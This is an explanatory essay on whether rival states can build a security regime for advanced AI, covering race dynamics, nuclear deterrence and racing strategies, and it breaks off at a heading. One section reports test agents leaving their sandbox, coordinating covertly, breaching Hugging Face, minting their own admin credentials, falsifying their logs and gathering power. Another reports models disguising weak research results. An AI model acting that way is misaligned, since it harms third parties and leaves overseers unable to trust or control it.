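# International security regimes for advanced AI and the risk of unilateral dominance

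## Why one state's AI project can threaten every other state

An international security regime for advanced AI would be a set of rules and expectations under which rival states restrain themselves because they expect the others to do the same. No such regime covered the most capable AI systems in December 2026, although the United States and China held talks on AI that year. Strategists have proposed creating one through threats to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, a treaty that halts development, a project that states run jointly, or direct bargaining between Washington and Beijing. Others would rather their own country win the race first and set the rules afterwards. All these positions reflect the worry that one country's AI project could leave every other country worse off, whether the project succeeds or goes wrong.

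### How companies build frontier AI

The most capable AI systems at any given time, known as frontier systems, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers start with random weights and have the network predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions more accurate. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers don't specify the network's behaviour in advance, so they learn what it will do mostly by testing it.

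Chips matter so much because training AI takes a great deal of arithmetic. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. One chip would take about 8,000 years to finish the run, while 100,000 chips together would take a month. AI researchers call this computing power "compute" and measure it in operations or in chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a decade or more in which developers steadily improved performance by using ever more data and compute.

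Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can run at once, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to uranium in the nuclear age. According to the paper, a country's power may come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

### The argument in two branches

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Forecasts of its arrival vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts whose combined estimate gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They note that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly. One reason to expect rapid progress is that AI can help with AI research. Better systems would then build better successors sooner, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion.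 Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that a state could gain from such a system. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its adversaries in most contests, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome that deterrent, perhaps by locating every missile submarine or shooting down any retaliatory strike. This second level is usually called decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed states. If a state uses such an advantage without the others' consent, the result is unilateral dominance.

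The alternative is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues combine these points into the argument that most proposals in this area rest on. If a state builds superintelligence and controls it, its rivals are powerless against it, and if the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including the builder. A rival therefore has reason to object without knowing which will happen.

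The branch about success needs four premises:

- Someone can build superintelligence in the foreseeable future.
- The leader stays ahead long enough to profit, so rivals can neither catch up by their own work nor steal the result.
- Superior AI converts into power over states that have nuclear weapons.
- Rivals cannot rely on the winner's restraint.

Strategists dispute the second and third premises most. The last premise is easy to satisfy, because a government that merely doubts its rival's good intentions already has a reason to act.

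The argument about failure instead assumes that a very capable system may pursue goals its operators did not choose, that they may be unable to shut it down, and that the damage would cross borders. Many of its defenders also assume that states racing to develop AI will skimp on safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, and that an AI beyond human control might itself end up at the top.

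Loss of control endangers the state building the AI as well as its rivals, so a government that took the risk seriously would have a motive to slow down even without pressure from abroad. Dominance endangers only the other states, and a government confident of keeping control may see the prospect of it as a reason to go ahead. The argument also leaves out intermediate cases, such as AI that makes a country much richer without putting its rivals at its mercy, or an allied state that would accept the winner's supremacy.

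### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence on the control branch comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

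Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed were among these 198. Stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in the directory names of a shared software store. Staff of METR, an evaluation organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

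METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they assumed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI noticed on July 19, after missing earlier chances. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and on June 27 responders traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face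 breach* (2026) adds that in a separate test run, another internal model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and created a new administrator credential for itself.

The incident is directly relevant to the premise that capable systems may act against their operators' intentions. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably out of bounds but went ahead anyway; one hesitated until another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. Agents also researched ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for any control scheme that relies on such logs.

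The evidence that operators cannot stop the system is much weaker. The agents described in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, did escape OpenAI's control for eleven days, but the company began shutting the runs down once it noticed. OpenAI also found that the system prompt and software setup of its public product could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself after the incident, and METR's agreed scope excluded both the effectiveness of safeguards and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents did seek power as a means to an end. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access,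 information and credentials that might be useful to the group. The purpose of the attack was still to pass a test, and pursuing that goal was enough to harm a third party.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. If the victim had been a foreign government's network, officials there would have spent those four days deciding whether another country had attacked them.

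### The gap between the United States and China

The scenario in which one state's project succeeds depends on that state having a lead, and so far the United States has led. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

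Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, finds that the performance gap between US and Chinese AI models has "effectively closed", with the two countries' models trading the lead several times since early 2025 (quoted in Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, 2026). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the remaining difference as 2.7%.

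The two sources disagree partly because they use different units. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag equals about eight points. That looks very small as a percentage, since a leading model scored about 152 in December 2025. The conversion is also rough. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points in early 2026 but a lag of only four months. The sources also conflict on who led when, and the difference in units cannot explain that.

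Seven months is the more useful figure for strategy because it is the time a rival would have to wait. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adopts it as a working assumption and notes that small changes in the figure may strongly affect states' incentives in negotiating an agreement. The figure covers only public models. The model that drove the July break-in was never meant for release, and a foreign government cannot easily see such systems when estimating its own lag.

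Investment is an indirect guide to computing capacity, since it pays for chips and data centres. The United States leads in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion according to Caixin Global. A lead in buildings alone might not last long. Finke cites a frontier data centre that was built in about four months.

Whether a seven-month lead could be decisive depends on the pace of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, seven months would equal almost six years of ordinary progress.

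### The security dilemma and the conditions for a regime

Rivalry over advanced AI can end badly even if neither side wants dominance. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so that they respond in kind. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, and they warn that American racing could provoke one.

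The political scientist Robert Jervis compared such situations to two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the rest go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, but each hunter must trust the others to stay. Jervis used the game to show why states with a shared goal may still fail to cooperate. Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited, gain little by exploiting others, gain a lot from mutual cooperation and lose a lot from mutual defection. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack, and if states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

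AI does poorly on several of these criteria. If the argument about a successful project is right, a state that is exploited could be permanently subjugated. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and outsiders cannot count AI capability as they count missiles. But the risk of losing control makes racing less attractive, even to the likely winner.

Suppose a government values sole dominance at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and a catastrophe that spares nobody at 0. If its rival holds back, racing has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p), where p is the government's own estimate of the chance of losing control. Once p exceeds 40%, the government does better by holding back too, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. Mutual restraint still requires trust, because a government that expects its rival to race may prefer to race as well.

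In a 1982 article, *Security Regimes*, Jervis asked when states manage to build that trust into something durable. He defined a security regime as the principles, rules and norms that let states hold back in the belief that others will reciprocate, and he required more of it than the pursuit of short-run self-interest. He gave four conditions for one to form:

1. The great powers want a regime: they prefer a more regulated world to one in which every state acts for itself.
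2. Each believes that the others also value mutual security and cooperation.
3. No major power thinks that expansion is the best way to be safe.
4. The powers regard war, and the pursuit of security by each state alone, as costly.

For AI, the nearest counterpart to expansion in the third condition is a bid for superintelligence ahead of everyone else.

Jervis set a demanding standard for a security regime. He thought that the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers moderated their rivalry after the Napoleonic Wars, met it. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union did not, because each side's restraint followed too directly from its power and interests at the time. States that hold back only because others would stop them also fall short. It is therefore unclear whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the system of threatened sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues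 call a deterrence regime, would qualify. The Concert's members learned restraint after a generation of war, and Jervis later observed that concerts had formed only after major wars against a would-be hegemon.

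## Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The argument that AI could let one state dominate all others has four steps. First, AI does more and more of AI research, so progress speeds up. Second, the first state where this happens pulls away from its rivals, even if it began only slightly ahead. Third, it uses its superior AI to invent and build new weapons. Fourth, these weapons overcome nuclear deterrence, which would otherwise protect even a much weaker state. There is now fairly good evidence for the beginning of this argument, but very little for its end.

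In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the faster AI goes from human level to far beyond it, the more likely one project is to get there before any competitor can catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the rivalry with China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that the military advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, rather than a single new weapon. Subnuclear dominance, their term, requires only the first three steps because the rival's nuclear weapons still deter the leader, while a strategic monopoly requires all four.

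Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert expectations into three groups:

- **Dominance:** the first actor to build superintelligence controls it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else.
- **Extinction:** humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or never regains its power.
- **Replacement:** AI takes over some or most human work but does not overturn the economic and military order.

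People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether its operators can control it. The groups overlap, and many experts hedge between the two views. For example, several of the paper's quotations for the dominance doctrine come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who also warn of loss of control.

### The arithmetic of a lead

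Suppose the follower trails the leader by seven months, the average gap that Epoch AI measured between US and Chinese models, and the leader's AI then becomes good enough to make progress ten times faster. The follower, still moving at the old pace, needs seven months to reach the same point. By then the leader has made seventy months of old-pace progress. When the follower speeds up too, both advance at the new pace and the gap stops growing, so the follower stays seventy months behind in old-pace progress, which is still seven months in calendar time.

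The lead at that moment equals the speed-up multiplied by the delay before the follower matches it. Changing either number changes the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Leader's speed-up | Follower's delay | Resulting lead, in months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10× | 7 months | 70 |
| Follower already works at 4× with weaker AI | 10× | 1.75 months | 17.5 |
| Spies deliver the leader's AI after one month | 10× | 1 month | 10 |
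| Smaller speed-up | 2× | 7 months | 14 |

Theft could suddenly shorten the delay before rivals catch up, because a trained model is a set of files that a spy can copy. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model on a large scale.

Diffusion, the spread of capabilities through products and publications, works more gradually. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. A state with no frontier laboratory can therefore download a model with abilities that were at the frontier about half a year ago. To protect its lead, a government could restrict what its companies release, but it could not stop foreign companies from publishing their own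 models.

The table also assumes that the speed-up lasts. The leader might instead run short of chips for experiments after gaining 24 months' worth of progress, and fall back to the old pace. It would reach that point in less than two and a half months, with a lead of about 29 months. The follower would get its own speed-up in month seven and need only two and a half months to cut the gap back to seven months. The leader would therefore have a few months to use its advantage. If instead each improvement sped up the next, the gap would pass seventy months and keep widening.

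### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data on models, compute and staffing, and also interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

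Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At these speeds, a seven-month delay would produce a lead of about 8 to 20 months. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

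Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithm quality, so she calculates that if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She rounds this to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

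Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate of the labour speed-up needed today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

"Ten times faster research" can therefore mean that researchers work ten times as fast or that overall progress is ten times as fast. In the first case, Cotra's model implies that overall progress only doubles in speed, so the seven-month lead becomes 14 months. In the second, the lead becomes 70 months, but by the same formulas researchers would have to work roughly 200 to 360 times as fast, unless AI also accelerated the supply of chips.

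Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he concludes from METR's findings that companies will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He also thinks a doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute prevents any large speed-up. But a shortage could still prevent one later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

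Google DeepMind's experience has been less clear. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also linked it to a faster launch schedule.

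The two statements are compatible if AI's help mostly made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The company could then depend heavily on AI without improving its models any faster. More frequent releases don't prove that progress is faster either, since each release may be a smaller improvement.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do a whole research project alone. It gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for running time, while Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups disguised how little they had found. The test covered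 only one invention, and newer models with prior knowledge of it did better but still did not match it.

METR's tests of public models show a similar divide between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated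 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

These results are consistent if AI makes human researchers much faster but cannot yet replace them. That speedup is enough to widen a lead somewhat. The tenfold case is still an extrapolation, and it depends on how soon models learn to choose good research directions and whether chips become the bottleneck.

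### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even a very large lead in AI would not give a state dominance over rivals that could still destroy its cities. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. States protect their ability to retaliate by keeping nuclear weapons on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy these weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or keep the launch order from getting through.

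AI might help a state find, intercept or disable an opponent's nuclear weapons. Submarines hidden at sea and launchers that keep moving are hard to destroy because they are hard to find, but a sufficiently capable system might locate them by combining faint signals from many sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. Hendrycks and colleagues call a sea without hiding places a "transparent ocean". For missile defence, Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. AI hackers might also disable launch communications or the weapons themselves. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could attack command centres and nuclear forces especially quickly.

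The political scientist James Fearon rejects the conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Economic size and conventional strength therefore count for much less than they used to. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that grew enormously rich through AI would face the same obstacle.

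A disarming strike would have to succeed against many targets at once. Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one submarine survives. Even if the attacker has a 99% chance against each submarine, there is still almost a 10% chance that one survives. One missile submarine can destroy many cities. In reality the chances would be linked, since a new detection method might find every submarine, or an unexpected countermeasure might keep it from finding any. Fearon points out that the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. He doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds when thousands of uncertain steps must all go right.

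The defender could also make the task harder, even without advanced AI of its own:

- **Against detection:** it could deploy decoys, or keep missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot reach them.
- **Against missile defence:** it could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country ahead of time. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.
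- **Against cyberattack:** it could isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and issue codes on paper. Disrupted communications can recover, so a cyberattack would have to accompany a physical strike or the overthrow of the government.

Fearon also cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no AI could solve the sensor-fusion problem well enough for a disarming strike. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, though, and an attacker might manage with an approximate answer. Geist's more practical argument is that the defender can keep adding decoys until the search becomes unmanageable.

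Rendall and colleagues question whether humans can judge if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had anticipated this objection, arguing that there is no way to discuss policy if people may imagine any ability that physics allows. Racing would make no sense either, he argued, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Rendall and colleagues respond that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable.

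The answer depends on what kind of AI the leading state has. Fearon's case against a decisive advantage is strong if the AI works like an enormous staff of excellent scientists and engineers, who would still face hidden targets and untested plans. His case is much weaker if the AI has abilities that nobody can now describe. Fearon is not sure what a state could do against AI that quickly learned to brainwash or extort the state's leaders.

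### From designs to deployed weapons

Seventy months of AI progress would not automatically produce as much military progress. Fearon gives the example of an AI system that has brilliant ideas for drone swarms, but someone still has to build the factories, organise production and train the forces. Each stage involves many decisions by people and organisations with different aims. If the leader's advantage lasted only a few months, most of that time might pass before new weapons were produced. Automated industry could shorten the wait, but the robots and factories would also take time to build. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because a state can deploy software almost immediately.

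Slow production also affects the defender, which needs time to build decoys, hide weapons and redesign its communications, and may not start until it notices the danger. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a nuclear force that did not change. He expects the defender to respond, but how quickly it does so would depend on its politics and institutions. His conclusion covers well-protected forces, so a small or neglected arsenal could be in more danger.

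Dominance below the nuclear level is easier to achieve because the leading state does not need to find every submarine. Fearon accepts that one-sided AI superiority in cyberwarfare could greatly help conventional operations, at least for a while, by disabling the opponent's sensors and communications while protecting the attacker's own. China, for example, might use AI-improved targeting to disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour defenders in ground warfare once several states have it, since attackers expose themselves when they advance.

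Nuclear weapons would still limit what the winner could demand. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. A state that leads in AI might therefore win many disputes over things its rivals value less, but still be unable to overthrow their governments safely.

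### The danger of believing in dominance

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection edited at RAND, a US research organisation, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect about AI. Fear that a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that a state's mere belief that an adversary can locate its nuclear weapons might undermine mutual assured destruction.

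Leaders already talk as if winning the AI race would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. If Anthropic withholds its most informative evidence about AI-driven research from the public, a foreign government has to guess how far ahead the company is, and a cautious military planner will probably guess high. However, Rendall and colleagues also note that many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it.

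Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. One state might disperse its missiles because it suspects its rival can now find them. The rival sees the missiles moving and suspects an attack. Each then has a reason to fire first, although neither wanted war when the crisis began.

Countermeasures that preserve a deterrent can add to the danger. Fearon notes that a state worried about hacking could program its missiles before launch to need no further contact, but then nobody could correct a mistaken order after launch. Rendall and colleagues think that weaker nuclear powers might be tempted to automate launch decisions, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly did. A state could also hide a bomb near a rival's port to preserve the threat of retaliation even if the rival had a perfect missile shield, but if the rival found the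 bomb during a crisis, it would probably conclude that an attack had begun.

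## Winning the race first and setting the rules afterwards

Some strategists see the prospect of a decisive advantage as a reason to gain it first. They want the United States, alone or with its allies, to build superintelligence before China and then use its lead to set international rules. They expect such rules to hold only once one side has clearly won.

### Aschenbrenner's plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner described this strategy in the chapters *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project* of *Situational Awareness*. The United States would build a lead of about two years over China, then use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its systems. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. It would stay out of China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits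 of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and give up any project of its own.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as defence contractors, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He considered government protection essential because Chinese spies could otherwise steal the model weights and wipe out the US lead. Close allies would join under an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including non-democracies, could share the benefits if they built no superintelligence themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo the bomb.

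The plan depends on a large lead. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. Epoch AI estimates that the actual gap averages seven months, which is much closer to two months than to two years. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of it.

The offer to China also comes at a dangerous moment, because a state has most reason to attack when it learns that it is about to lose for good. Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and hoped the deal would prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But China would have to believe a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer resist, which arguably requires more trust than the treaty he dismisses as fanciful would.

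### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him as proposing that the coalition use "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

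Aschenbrenner's final bargain would leave China's system of government alone, whereas Amodei's coalition would use its advantage to spread democracy. Amodei's plan therefore gives China's rulers even less reason to accept defeat without resisting.

Amodei has since put more weight on chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that someone will probably build the decisive systems during those years. Denying China chips and chipmaking equipment would therefore give democracies a buffer they could use to develop AI more carefully. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes a coalition whose members would share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. It might start with democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards,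 ideally until it included the whole world. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) also urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

The RealClearPolicy opinion piece *The AI Arms Race* (2026) objects that export restrictions pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chains, and that chip sales to China hurt Anthropic rather than the United States. Amodei has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. A bigger problem is that Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones since 2023, although the United States restricted chip exports for much of that time. The gap might have been smaller without the restrictions, but a lead of several years in chips has not produced a similar lead in models.

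### The call for a Manhattan Project, and US policy since

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General ...". AGI usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as very capable humans, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

The case for racing depends partly on whether the goal is AGI or superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which a country that developed it slightly later could still do. The argument that the first state wins everything applies much better to superintelligence, which the Commission did not name as its goal.

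The United States has not adopted any of these plans in full. Competing private companies still build the frontier systems. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance", and that it cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation. But it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In June 2026 he welcomed an executive order that gave the government a somewhat greater role in AI, and he backed two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

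US policy has therefore adopted the competitive rhetoric of the racing strategy but not the measures that were supposed to make racing safe. There is no merged, heavily guarded project, and chips still reach the rival. Aschenbrenner also assumed that the government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, or pursue the goals its developers intended.

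### Why supporters of racing distrust agreements

Aschenbrenner's main argument against a treaty is that cheating would bring too great an advantage. He compares partial and complete nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to large cuts because each kept thousands of warheads, and a few hundred secret ones would not have changed much. If no country had nuclear weapons, the first to build some in secret could threaten all the others. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would resemble complete disarmament, since a lead of only months might be decisive.

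This argument is only as strong as the case for a decisive advantage. If a few months' lead would not let a state defeat a nuclear power, a cheater would gain less, and the other parties would have time to respond.

Supporters also fear that AI could make dictatorship permanent. Today's dictators need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. Robotic police would obey, and AI could search everyone's communications for signs of dissent. Amodei adds that a balance of power between states would not remove this danger, because each autocracy could still use AI to repress its own people. This is a serious objection to treaties that only keep states from dominating one another, but it also applies to Aschenbrenner's plan. If the United States won the race and then kept its promise not to interfere, the Chinese government could go on repressing its people.

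The last reason is speed. Aschenbrenner doubts that governments which have struggled with climate treaties could agree on AI in time, and Amodei sees no way to enforce a halt on authoritarian countries. But slow politics also hinders racing. Amodei's coalition would need new laws in many countries, and he complains that US policymakers have largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation.

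### The Manhattan Trap

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy harms America's own security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Katzke and Futerman develop this kind of argument in detail. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. They think the case for racing needs both premises, but argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous.

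The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of such a war:

- **China does not understand what is at stake.** In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
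- **The United States hides its progress.** This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- **China expects to win.** It would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

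The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew very fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up. But fast growth would leave engineers little time to develop new ways to control it.

The third danger is concentrated power at home. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it against domestic opponents as well as foreign ones, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

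### What a defender of racing can deny

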